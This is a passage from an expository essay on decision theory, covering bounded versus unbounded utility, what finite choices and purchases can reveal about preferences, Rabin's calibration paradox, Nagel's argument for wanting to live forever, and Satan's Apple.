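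Someone who wants to keep full separability can instead reject the assumption that good in one place always makes up for a loss in another. We could put one ceiling on the value of our own galaxy and another on the value of distant galaxies, then add the two values. Distant lives would then have no effect on which local option is better, and total value would remain bounded. The drawback is that it would matter where happy people live. Once the distant galaxies were near their ceiling, no number of additional lives there could make up for a large loss here. With some further assumptions, separability and stochastic dominance rule out recklessness altogether.

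Russell finds the same pattern in an argument by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Someone who rejects recklessness can be in a position where a risky option is better as long as she doesn't know how many happy people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Yet she knows it would stop being better once she learned the number, whatever it was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness. He relies on the principle that if an option won't be better whatever you learn, it isn't better now. But reckless people violate this principle too. Ruth prefers the better of two gambles like the one built from ever-larger prizes, yet whatever she won in it, she would not prefer that prize to an unplayed ticket for the other gamble. Russell doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is true, and he thinks every consistent view is strange.

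### Ignoring tiny chances

Becoming more averse to risk isn't enough to make a person with unbounded utility refuse the devil's last ticket. In Lara Buchak's theory, a person can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose Ruth treats a chance of p as if it were p², so that one in a thousand counts as one in a million. On the linear function, she will still give up ten sure years for that chance if the prize is more than ten million years. Her caution means that the prize has to be larger, but a large enough prize will still lead her to gamble.

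In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the more drastic remedy of treating very small probabilities as zero. Several philosophers have recently revived the idea. Its simple form fails because nearly every outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. Ten happy years, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. If Ruth ignored every one, she would be indifferent to an even chance of ten happy years.

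Beckstead and Thomas offer supporters of this view a better version. In it, Ruth ignores the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties, instead of ignoring improbable outcomes one by one. If her threshold is one in 100,000, she disregards a prize when her total chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, so how she describes the outcomes no longer matters.

With this threshold and the linear function, she refuses the devil's last ticket, but only after accepting more than 11,500 trades. By then her chance of surviving the night is barely above one in 100,000, which is hardly more sensible than taking all 50,000. A higher threshold would stop her sooner, but she would then have to ignore some risks that people reasonably insure against.

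The threshold also makes her extremely timid about chances near it. She would not prefer a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives to a chance just above it of creating one, even if the two chances differed by only a few trillionths of a per cent. Making the threshold vague might soften this result, but near the threshold she would still care far more about minute changes in probability than about the number of lives.

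*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) is mainly about how to assign values to infinite options, where many theories rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. Because similar problems arise with large enough finite prizes, it tentatively suggests that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand, not in the values of the options. Such a limit could explain why nobody is obliged to sacrifice a city for a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a vast number of happy lives. It wouldn't help the person on the deathbed, who has no obligation and only wants to know which ticket is better for her.

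## What finitely many choices can show

An observer couldn't tell from Grace's and Leo's trades with the devil whether their utility had a ceiling, and couldn't tell from a questionnaire either, however long it was.

Suppose Ruth's friend spends a year asking her to choose between amounts of life, rival goods and gambles. Her answers are consistent, meaning that at least one utility function fits them all. But other functions fit them equally well and give different results for immense spans of years, so he can't work out from her answers alone how much she would want such a span.

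### Continuing the curve

Let N be the largest number of years in any of the friend's questions, and let u be a utility function that fits Ruth's answers. Keep the values of u for the rivals and for every amount up to N, and throw away the rest. Above N, replace them with either of these:

- without a ceiling: u(N) + (n − N)
- with a ceiling: u(N) + 1 − 2^(−(n − N))

A gamble's expected utility depends only on the utilities of its outcomes. Every outcome the friend asked about is either a rival or an amount no larger than N, so both new functions give every option the same value as before. Both therefore fit all of Ruth's answers, even though one rises without limit and the other never reaches u(N) + 1.

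A continuation towards a ceiling need not have an unnatural bend at N by which the friend could detect it. Suppose he asked about spans of up to eighty years and the linear function, n/10, fits all of Ruth's answers. Each continuation below starts at eighty years with a value of 8 and the same slope as the linear function.

| Continuation above 80 years | Formula | n = 81 | n = 90 | n = 120 | n = 1,000 |
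|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | n/10 | 8.10 | 9 | 12 | 100 |
| Levelling | 9 − e^(−(n − 80)/10) | 8.10 | 8.63 | 8.98 | just under 9 |
| Falling | 8 + (n − 80)/10 − (n − 80)²/100 | 8.09 | 8 | −4 | −8,364 |

He can ask about a thousand years and eliminate at least two of these curves. But N is then 1,000, and he can draw three new curves that agree up to that point. Asking more questions about smaller amounts doesn't help either, because the proof would still work if he asked infinitely many questions, as long as none went beyond some fixed amount.

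Gambles like the St Petersburg game have no largest prize, so the proof doesn't cover them. But Leo's preference for such a game over 10^1,000 guaranteed years doesn't support the friend's argument, because someone with a bounded utility function would make the same choice if its upper bound were high enough.

### Which claims a choice can settle

Whether choices can settle a claim depends largely on where the words "some" and "every" occur in it.

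| Claim | Can finitely many choices confirm it? | Can they refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years beat the library | Yes | Yes |
| Some number of years beats the library | Yes | No |
| More years are always better | No | Yes |
| One concert beats any number of crosswords | No | Yes |
| For every rival, some number of years beats it | No | No |
| Any chance of enough years beats any sure number | No | No |
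| The utility of years is bounded | No | No |
| The utility of years is unbounded | No | No |

If Ruth picks thirty years over the library, she confirms that she prefers some number of years to it. But if she turns down thirty, and then three hundred, the friend still can't conclude that she would turn down three thousand.

Conversely, a single choice of the shorter life refutes the claim that more is always better, while even a thousand choices of the longer life leave open what she would choose next. The students in Murcia who preferred 13 years in a poor state of health to 57 refuted the claim for that state.

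The Archimedean condition combines both difficulties. Suppose Ruth would save her old friend's life rather than have a thousand more years. This doesn't refute the condition, because on the logarithmic function she would make the same choice but prefer 1,331 years to saving him. If she chose the thousand years instead, that would confirm the condition only for this rival, and the next rival might be stronger. If there were only, say, twelve rivals, finding a number of years she prefers to each would confirm the condition completely.

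Finitely many choices also can't show him whether Ruth's utility is bounded. To show that it has a ceiling, he would have to rule out every larger amount that might exceed it, and to show that it has none, he would have to find amounts that exceed each of infinitely many proposed ceilings.

### Testing the Archimedean condition

Ruth's dictionary ranking of concerts and crosswords seems a clear violation of the Archimedean condition, since no number of crosswords makes up for one fewer concert. Yet her choices can never show this. Suppose the friend offers her collections with at most 500 crosswords. He can then score each collection as

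501 × concerts + crosswords.

An extra concert adds 501 points, and a difference in crosswords is worth at most 500, so this score ranks every collection he offered exactly as Ruth does. But it also ranks 502 crosswords above one concert. The same choices could therefore come from someone who violates the condition or from someone who satisfies it.

The continuity condition of expected utility theory, often called the Archimedean axiom, has the same feature. Suppose Ruth prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to death. If she refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for the extra pound, and then a one-in-a-billion risk, she hasn't violated continuity, because at some still smaller risk she might find the gamble exactly as good as a certain £1.

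Theorists of measurement therefore often treat the Archimedean axiom as a technical assumption needed to represent a ranking by ordinary numbers, rather than as a hypothesis to test by itself. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) take a similar view of a related continuity condition, which requires that if one option is not preferred to another, the same holds for pairs of options very close to them. They call this condition necessary because without it no finite amount of data supports any meaningful inference.

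Such conditions still matter, since Arrow's proof that utility must be bounded relies on continuity. But his theorem doesn't show that anyone's actual choices reveal a bound, because finitely many choices can't establish continuity.

### What purchases reveal

Economists often study purchases rather than answers to questions. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the other. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, provided that her preferences are locally non-satiated, because she could have afforded something better than the other basket.

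In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a locally non-satiated preference exactly when the purchases contain no cycle of a certain kind. In such a cycle, the shopper reveals that she likes each basket at least as much as the next, and strictly prefers at least one basket to the next. He also proved that whenever such a preference fits, so does a continuous, concave utility function that always rises with more of each good. Concave means that the function's slope never increases along any straight line.

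The proof builds this function from the purchases. Suppose the shopper buys basket xₜ at prices pₜ, and write pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. If the purchases contain no such circle, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

*New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) calls these the Afriat inequalities. Each purchase then gives a formula, uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ), and the utility of a basket x is the smallest value these formulas give. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains, each formula is continuous, concave and strictly increasing, so the minimum of finitely many of them is too.

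For example, Ruth has £6 to spend in a café. On Monday coffee costs £1 and cake £2, and she buys four coffees and one cake. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and she buys one coffee and four cakes. Each basket would have cost £9 on the other day, so her purchases are consistent. If both values of u are 6 and both values of λ are 1, the utility of c coffees and k cakes is the smaller of

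c + 2k and 2c + k.

Each of her baskets has a utility of 6, the most she could get for her money that day. The function also gives a thousand coffees and a thousand cakes a utility of 3,000, and it never stops rising as the amounts grow.

Ruth's purchases don't show that she would welcome a thousand cakes. If we capped the function at 20, it would still fit both purchases, because every basket she could afford scored 6 or less. Her purchases can't reveal satiation that begins beyond her budget, because she never had a chance to refuse amounts that large.

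More surprisingly, the theorem applies even if Ruth can afford all the coffee she wants. Suppose she wants no more than three coffees a day but always wants more cake. Her preferences are still locally non-satiated, so whatever she buys will also fit a utility function on which she always wants more coffee. Coffee costs money, and she buys a fourth cup only if she prefers it to anything else the money would buy. Someone who would get a little pleasure from a fourth cup might therefore stop at three too.

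Purchases also don't show whether each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. According to *New developments in revealed preference theory*, any purchases that fit the hypothesis that a consumer maximises a locally non-satiated utility function also fit the apparently much stronger hypothesis that she maximises a concave one. Finding a concave function that fits her purchases therefore shows only that they are consistent with one another.

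Ruth's purchases may not determine how she ranks even the baskets she bought. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) shows that purchases establish one chosen basket as at least as good as another only when every locally non-satiated utility function that fits the data ranks it at least as high. Neither of Ruth's café baskets was affordable when she bought the other, so some of these functions rank Monday's basket higher and others rank Tuesday's higher.

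### Recovering a preference from more and more choices

Chambers and colleagues study a more hopeful case, in which an experiment can continue indefinitely. An experimenter, Alice, offers her subject, Bob, one pair of options after another. After each choice, she picks any preference that fits all his choices so far. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the preferences she picks will converge to Bob's true preference.

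One obstacle is that Bob must choose even when he likes both options equally. Any set of answers he gives is therefore consistent with his being indifferent between all the options.

Chambers and colleagues exclude this sort of indifference by assuming that preferences are locally strict, which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Ruth's peaked function meets this condition even at its peak, because ten years are better than 9.9, although no small change would improve on ten. Her capped function doesn't meet it, because fifteen and twenty years are equally good and so are all the spans close to them. If Alice considered only amounts of life, she would have ruled out the capped function before asking anything.

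They also assume that Bob's preferences are complete and continuous, though not that they are transitive. In a second model, Bob makes mistakes, but more than half the time he chooses the option he prefers. Alice looks for the preference that disagrees with as few of his choices as possible, and with enough data her estimates again converge.

These results don't conflict with the extension proof, because they concern the limit of an unending experiment. For Alice to learn how Bob ranks ever larger amounts, her offers would have to keep growing too. Even then, no stage of the experiment tells her whether his utility has a ceiling. Consider the functions

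k(1 − e^(−n/(10k))), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Each function has a ceiling of k, but as k grows, the value at any given amount n approaches n/10. Alice's estimate could therefore be bounded at every stage and still approach an unbounded preference.

### How a small refusal can imply a ceiling

To draw conclusions about unlimited amounts from limited choices, the friend needs an assumption that restricts how the curve can continue. Under such an assumption, a theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000 implies that a person who refuses a modest bet has bounded utility for money.

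Suppose someone maximises expected utility, and her utility for total wealth, U, is concave. At every wealth level, she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Her refusal at wealth w means that

U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100).

In other words, the next 110 dollars would add no more utility than the last 100 did, so each dollar above w is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each dollar below it. Because utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this range is worth no more than the average for the upper 110, and a dollar at the bottom is worth no less than the average for the lower 100. Marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, is therefore at most 10/11 as high at w + 110 as at w − 100. It falls by at least 1/11 over every $210.

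Let m be the marginal utility of a dollar at her present wealth. The next $210 can add at most 210m, the $210 after that at most 10/11 of this amount, and so on. All the money in the world can therefore add no more than

210m × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210m × 11 = 2,310m.

So her utility has a ceiling. In the other direction, each $210 she loses hurts at least 11/10 as much as the $210 before. The first costs her at least 210m, and losing eight lots, or $1,680, costs at least

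210m × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,401m.

This is more than the 2,310m that any gain could add, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any amount, however large.

Rabin's published figure is lower, at $1,000, because he divides the gains and losses into finer steps. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) describes the same result at a tenth of the scale. Someone who always refuses to risk $10 to win $11 must refuse any 50-50 bet that could lose her $100.

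In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) give a simpler example, which Hansson published in 1988. At every wealth level x, a person is indifferent between gaining $1 for certain and an even chance of gaining $3 or nothing. The function 1 − aˣ, where a is about 0.618, fits these preferences and never reaches 1. A sure dollar adds 0.382 × aˣ to its value. No prize can add more than aˣ, so a quarter chance of one adds at most 0.25 × aˣ. The person therefore prefers a sure dollar to a quarter chance of $1 million.

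In both examples, the conclusion depends on the person refusing the bet at every wealth level, which means infinitely many refusals. If she refuses only at some wealth levels, the ceiling is no longer guaranteed. Harrison and colleagues report a limited version of Rabin's result, for someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110 only while her wealth is between $100 and $300,000. With $290,000, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. But her utility could rise in a straight line above $300,000, and then a large enough gain would persuade her to bet.

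### Objections to Rabin's premises

Hardly anyone would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion, so at least one of the premises must be false of ordinary people. Perhaps they don't maximise expected utility, don't treat each gain or loss as a change in their total wealth, or don't refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth.

Rabin blamed expected utility theory and suggested that people dislike losses from their current position more than they like equal gains. Safra and Segal later proved, in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008), that similar arguments apply to general theories that don't use expected utility, so replacing it isn't enough by itself.

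Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports another objection, from Cox and Sadiraj, that Rabin's problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not that of income. If people assign utility to gains and losses themselves, their refusals at different wealth levels all concern the same short stretch of the utility curve, between a loss of $100 and a gain of $110. Because the refusals don't cover successive stretches of the curve, they imply nothing about large gains.

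Suppose losses count twice as much as gains for Ruth, and otherwise every dollar counts the same. She refuses an even bet on losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, because 110 − 200 is negative. Yet she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining anything above $2,000. She makes the refusals in Rabin's premise, but her utility has no upper bound.

Bleichrodt and colleagues reply that this "utility of income" is another name for reference dependence, in which people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point. They regard it as a departure from expected utility theory rather than a defence of it. They add that many researchers, though not all, consider it irrational to let the reference point affect a choice between the same final sums. Whichever label is used, the friend can't infer a ceiling from Ruth's refusals unless he knows what her utility is a function of.

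They also tested the idea on 77 students in Rotterdam, 88 per cent of whom refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. A later pair of questions offered the same final sums but described them differently. When the gamble could bring a loss from money the students had just received, 78 per cent chose the safe option. When the choice was between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing, 62 per cent did. The difference is modest, but there should be none if the students cared only about final wealth.

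### Whether people refuse at every wealth level

Other critics question whether anyone would keep refusing small bets as their wealth changed. Harrison and colleagues cite thought experiments by Watt, and by Palacios-Huerta and Serrano, in which this premise implies an implausible degree of caution. A defender of the premise can point out that people with very different wealth refuse small bets, so it seems likely that one person would also refuse them at each of those levels. But Harrison and colleagues object that different people may have different utility functions, so the test has to vary the same person's wealth.

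They did this with 590 students at Georgia State University, who each made 28 choices. For example, a student could have $15 for certain or an even chance of $7 or $25. Later, she might choose between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. Both bets have a possible loss of $8 and a possible gain of $10, but the second starts from $120 more. The estimated probability of a safe choice fell from 68 per cent at $15 to 33 per cent at $135, so these students didn't refuse small bets at every level.

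The result may not show how wealth affects choices. An extra $120 is a tiny change in most people's total wealth, even most students', so if their utility were a smooth function of total wealth, the money would hardly change their attitude to an $8 loss. Perhaps the students compared $8 with the sum on the screen, and found it large next to $15 and small next to $135. If so, the experiment counts less against the refusals than against the assumption that people add their winnings to everything else they own.

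The result also depends on who takes part. In an earlier version with the same title, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2016) reported that the choices of a large sample of Danish adults, unlike those of the American students, did not contradict Rabin's premise. They concluded that the implausible predictions do apply to this broader population, which they considered arguably more interesting.

Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, had already varied wealth over a much wider range. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that a majority of the 41 German students in that study refused an even chance of losing €100 or gaining €110 at each of six wealth levels from €3,000 to €110,000. Two groups of students in India also refused small bets, in rupees, at each of several wealth levels. A casino arrangement gave the German students a small chance of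 actually being paid the large sums. Harrison and colleagues object that such unlikely wealth may have seemed hypothetical to the students.

This is better evidence for the premise, but the majorities at the six levels may not consist of the same people. And if a student refused at every level between the lowest and the highest, her marginal utility would have to fall to 10/11 of its previous value more than five hundred times. An extra euro at €110,000 would then be worth less than 1/10²¹ as much as an extra euro at €3,000. It is much more plausible that the students were judging gains and losses than that they cared so little about a second hundred thousand euros. Even taken literally, their choices don't show what happens to utility above the largest sum they considered.

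In *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, Lipman and Attema (2019) tested the pattern with goods closer to Ruth's. They asked 201 business students in Rotterdam about hypothetical gambles with their own remaining hours of life, and with illnesses, deaths and healthy years in the population. Each small gamble offered an even chance of gaining 11 units or losing 10, and each large one an even chance of gaining 10,000 or losing 100.

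In the simplest question about their own lives, 109 students refused to risk ten hours to gain eleven, but 94 of them accepted the large gamble, which could add more than a year. Across the six situations, between 43 and 64 per cent refused the small gamble but accepted the large one. Lipman and Attema didn't check whether the students would refuse the small gamble at every life expectancy, so we can't tell from the answers which of Rabin's premises failed. Still, anyone who inferred a low ceiling on the value of life from the small refusals would have been wrong about many of these students.

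Some students refused both gambles, as the inference predicts. There were 15 in the simplest question and 35 in a question about living with slight mobility problems. Lipman and Attema suggest that some of them may not have wanted to live longer in reduced health, or may have preferred not to gamble at all. A refusal that seems to confirm the ceiling can therefore have a different cause.

### When extrapolation is reasonable

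People can't avoid extrapolating, since nobody chooses among all possible amounts. Extrapolating is reasonable when there is evidence for the shape of the curve besides the choices it has to fit. The best evidence is often the person's reason for wanting the good. If Ruth wants ten more years to finish a history of her town, the friend can infer little from her choice about whether she would want an eleventh. If she wants them because she enjoys ordinary days, he has some reason to expect she would enjoy more of them.

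A reason can also show where the pattern stops. A charity that gives each dose of a vaccine to a different child has reason to value the thousandth dose about as highly as the first, but that reason doesn't apply to doses left over after every child has had one.

Extrapolation is also safer close to the amounts that someone has already considered. Suppose the friend has measured Ruth's utility up to N years, and its slope at N is s. If he may assume that more years never make her worse off and that the slope never increases, then for k further years

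u(N) ≤ u(N + k) ≤ u(N) + k × s.

Both assumptions need separate support. Maximal endurable times show that the first can fail in poor health, but it is more plausible for happy years. If both hold, the friend can make useful predictions about slightly longer lives. For example, if eighty years are worth 8 to Ruth and the slope there is 0.1 per year, ninety years must be worth between 8 and 9.

He can't reach immense amounts by repeating this step, because the uncertainty grows each time. At a thousand years, the friend's two assumptions allow any value from 8 to 100. The devil's deals rely on a similar mistake about repeated steps, since each trade looks much like the one before but the last is very different from the first.

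## From every finite amount to an endless supply

Every lifespan the devil offered was finite, even those with thousands of digits. Nagel goes further, arguing by induction from one more week to a life that never ends. He assumes that death is final and nothing follows it.

He states only a premise and a conclusion. With the steps between them filled in, the argument runs:

1. In any week of his life, if he had to choose between another week and death in five minutes, he would choose the week.
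2. So for every whole number n, he now prefers living n + 1 more weeks to living n. (Zero weeks means dying in five minutes.)
3. So for every n above zero, he now prefers living n more weeks to dying in five minutes.
4. So he would be glad to live forever.

Line 2 is claim (b), that more is always better, applied to weeks of life. Line 3 follows from it by induction, provided his preferences are transitive. The other two steps are less secure, and line 1 doesn't specify what condition he will be in.

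### Later choices and present preferences

Line 1 concerns choices that Nagel would make at many different times, and line 2 concerns what he prefers today.

Suppose Ruth is ill and each further week of life makes things worse for her by 1 unit. Dying at five minutes' notice makes things worse by 5 units, because she can't say goodbye, and dying with a week's notice or more doesn't make things worse. If someone suddenly offered her Nagel's choice, she would take the week, since 1 is less than 5. She would do the same if the choice came as a surprise in the tenth or hundredth week, because the earlier weeks would be over whatever she chose. But today she prefers one more week to two, and would rather die in five minutes than live another hundred weeks. So line 1 is true of her and line 2 is false.

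Even when the weeks would be pleasant, someone who would choose each one as it came may not now prefer the longer life. Suppose Ruth expects to develop dementia at eighty and to be content with it. At eighty-five she would happily choose each new week, but today she would rather die while she still recognises her children. Her friend may say that the older Ruth is better placed to judge what those weeks are like. That might be a good reason for Ruth to change her mind now, but it doesn't show that she already prefers the longer life.

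If her tastes stay the same and she enjoys every week, the step from line 1 to line 2 is much safer.

### Whether the weeks stay good

If "always" covers weeks in any condition, line 2 is false of nearly all the students in Murcia, who preferred fewer years in some poor states of health. If it covers only weeks in good condition, the argument can at most support an endless life of good weeks. That leaves open whether a human being could have such a life.

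Bernard Williams thought that preferring a finite amount of a good, such as life, does not show a preference for an unlimited amount. In *The Makropulos case* (2009), the online edition of an essay he published in 1973, he argues that it is good that we are not immortal. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been forty-two for three hundred years because of an elixir. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

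Williams thinks Elina's boredom is no accident. Some desires, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a book, give a person a reason to stay alive. Others, such as wanting dinner, matter only if the person will be alive anyway. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually use up everything that could give a person like her a reason to continue. If her character keeps changing, she may acquire new reasons, but that distant life may have so little to do with what she cares about now that she has no reason to look forward to it.

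If Elina's character stays the same, line 1 may be false, because at some point she would stop choosing another week. If her character changes, line 2 may not follow from line 1, because she might later welcome each week even though she doesn't want that life now. Neither problem depends on infinity, since Elina has had enough at 342.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) that some pleasures exhaust themselves but others are repeatable. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can, for example, may have no reason to climb it again. According to a summary on the website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks a person should space out repeatable pleasures rather than repeat them mechanically, and sees no good reason why they couldn't then continue without end.

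In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also reject the view that immortality must be boring, and point out that there are several kinds of immortality and several kinds of boredom. They list good food, music, art and sex among the experiences people want to have. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good*, the narrator drinks a favourite coffee, works on a novel or practises the piano, returns refreshed to physics a few days later, and wonders why this couldn't go on indefinitely.

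A finite number of pleasures can fill an endless life of this kind. If Ruth has thirty, and each recovers completely in thirty days, she can enjoy one at full strength every day forever. Suppose instead that each time she repeats a pleasure, it is only 99.9 per cent as strong as the time before. Each repetition still adds something, so line 2 still holds, but however often she repeats a pleasure, the total never exceeds a thousand times what it gave her the first time.

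Williams's argument requires the days to become worthless or bad, which could happen if each day took even a small effort. If this offsets 1 per cent of the value of a fresh pleasure, the fading pleasures are no longer worth the effort after about 4,600 repetitions, or 378 years. The disagreement between Williams and Fischer therefore depends on how completely pleasures recover over centuries, which nobody has been able to observe.

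Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong objection to a life that Ruth could never leave, but a weaker one if she can stop when she likes, as Elina does by refusing the elixir. In Nagel's weekly choice a person can always die instead, so even someone who would choose another week every time hasn't chosen a life they could never leave.

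### What induction proves

Suppose Fischer is right, and Ruth prefers n + 1 good weeks to n for every n. To prove by induction that every whole number from 1 up has some property, one shows that 1 has it and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. One good week is better for Ruth than dying in five minutes. If n weeks are better than dying in five minutes, then n + 1 weeks are too, because Ruth prefers them to n weeks. So every finite number of good weeks is better for her than dying in five minutes.

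An endless life doesn't last n weeks for any whole number n, so the proof doesn't cover it. Similarly, induction proves that every whole number is finite, because 1 is finite and adding 1 to a finite number gives another finite number. It doesn't prove that infinity is finite.

Ruth's preferences could satisfy the first three lines while an endless life was worth nothing to her. Suppose all she cares about is the money her granddaughter will inherit when she dies, and each week she lives adds £100 to it. If she never dies, her granddaughter never inherits. The value of her remaining life is then

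v(n) = 100n for every finite number of weeks n, and v(∞) = 0.

Ruth would choose another week every time, and she now prefers every longer finite life to every shorter one. But an endless life is no better for her than dying at once.

The missing premise is continuity at infinity, the assumption that the value of an endless amount is the limit that the values of the finite amounts approach. On the levelling function, the values approach 2, so an endless life would be worth 2, more than any finite life. On the linear function, the values grow without bound, so an endless life would need a value above all of them. This premise is separate from the continuity condition of expected utility theory, which concerns probabilities.

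Nagel could rely on the weaker claim that an endless life is at least as good as each finite one. The friend has a good argument for this claim when the weeks are happy, and it doesn't use induction. An endless happy life can have the same first thousand weeks as a life of a thousand weeks, followed by happy weeks that the shorter life lacks. It is then no worse in any week and better in infinitely many. The argument doesn't apply to the inheritance, because what Ruth values there isn't in any of her own weeks.

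This week-by-week comparison supports Nagel's conclusion better than his induction does. But it assumes that the first thousand weeks would be just as good in a life that never ended. Williams suggests that a life without death would be meaningless, and anyone who thinks a week's work matters partly because time is short would reject the assumption.

### Satan's Apple

If Ruth Nagel were offered her choice every week and always took the week, she would live forever, but her friend couldn't conclude from this that she wanted to. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) shows why with a puzzle called Satan's Apple.

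Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbers them. Eve may take any she likes, with no penalty unless she takes infinitely many, in which case God expels her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider the first piece by itself. If she takes only finitely many others, she can take the first piece too and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

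Suppose first that Eve makes all her decisions at once. Satan's reasoning is sound when there are finitely many options. If green trousers improve every outfit a person could wear, that person's best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best option, since she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that even if each piece is worth taking regardless of which others she takes, Eve need not take them all.

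Suppose instead that Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself to stop after the first million pieces, she avoids the disaster. Planning to stop doesn't help, because the next piece will be just as tempting. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece.

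To make this more plausible, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do and wants what is best for Eve, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every other adviser is in the same position. On this view, Eve makes no irrational choice and is ruined because she can't bind herself.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which relies on the principle that we shouldn't blame a decision rule for a disaster that strikes only people who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that the principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and that we should give it up.

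The puzzle has the same structure as the inheritance case. Suppose the pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to Eve, and expulsion is worth −1,000. Taking the first n pieces is then worth 1 − 2^(−n), which rises towards 1 as n grows. Taking all of them is worth 1 − 1,000, or −999. As n grows, the first n pieces include more and more of the full set, but the value of taking them doesn't approach the value of taking every piece. Philosophers call this a discontinuity at infinity.

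Eve's preferences therefore resemble circular ones. Each selection she makes is better than the last, yet she ends up with one worse than where she began. A trader could charge her a quarter of the value of each piece as she added it, which comes to ¼ in all, and then a further fee to exchange the whole apple for none of it. She would be back where she started, but poorer. Philosophers often treat being open to such a swindle as proof of irrational preferences. But it seems reasonable to care first about staying in the Garden and second about eating more apple. Unless Eve has some rational way to stop, being open to the swindle doesn't prove that she is irrational.

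She might stop if she considers what her past choices suggest about her future ones. Suppose that at the start she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she will take every piece, a 0.99 × ½ chance that she will stop after one, a 0.99 × ¼ chance that she will stop after two, and so on. The chance that she takes at least ten pieces and then stops is about 0.19 per cent. So if she has taken ten, she should be about 84 per cent confident that she will take them all, which is a good reason to refuse the eleventh if refusing would end the sequence.

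But if Eve becomes certain that she will stop in time, the danger disappears and the next piece is worth taking again. In one model of this back-and-forth, she keeps adjusting her confidence as she deliberates, and her confidence settles only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it. She might be certain that she would refuse the twentieth, but refusing it would be no better than refusing the twenty-first instead.

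Satan's Apple shows only that each choice in a series can be worth making even though the whole series leads to an outcome the person never wanted. It doesn't show that an endless life would be bad, because Eve is punished under the puzzle's rules for taking infinitely many pieces, and Nagel's argument includes no such penalty for Ruth if she lives infinitely many weeks.

### Giving infinite amounts their own values

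A more promising approach is to give endless amounts values that we can compare and calculate with. The ordinary symbol ∞ is too crude for this. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) consider three coin tosses that each give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000 units of utility and the third takes away 10,000. The second is the best and the third is the worst, but all three have an expected utility of ∞.

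Chen and Rubio use the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers. These include the real numbers and also infinite ones, such as ω, which is larger than every whole number. Ordinary arithmetic still works, so ω − 1 is less than ω, and ω is less than ω + 1. The three tosses are now worth ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, which puts them in the right order.

Some surreal numbers are infinitesimal, such as 1/ω, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. These help with continuity, the condition that gave Leo trouble. Suppose ten years are worth 1 to Ruth and an endless life is worth ω. She prefers any ordinary positive probability of endless life, however small, to ten sure years. But a probability of 1/ω is exactly as good as ten sure years, because 1/ω × ω = 1. By allowing such probabilities, Chen and Rubio prove, for a finite set of gambles, a version of von Neumann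 and Morgenstern's theorem in which utilities can be infinite.

The theorem starts from a person's preferences and shows that numbers can represent them. Numbers can represent Ruth's preferences whether she ranks an endless life infinitely far above ten years or cares only about the inheritance and considers an endless life worth nothing. So the theorem doesn't support Nagel's conclusion over its denial.

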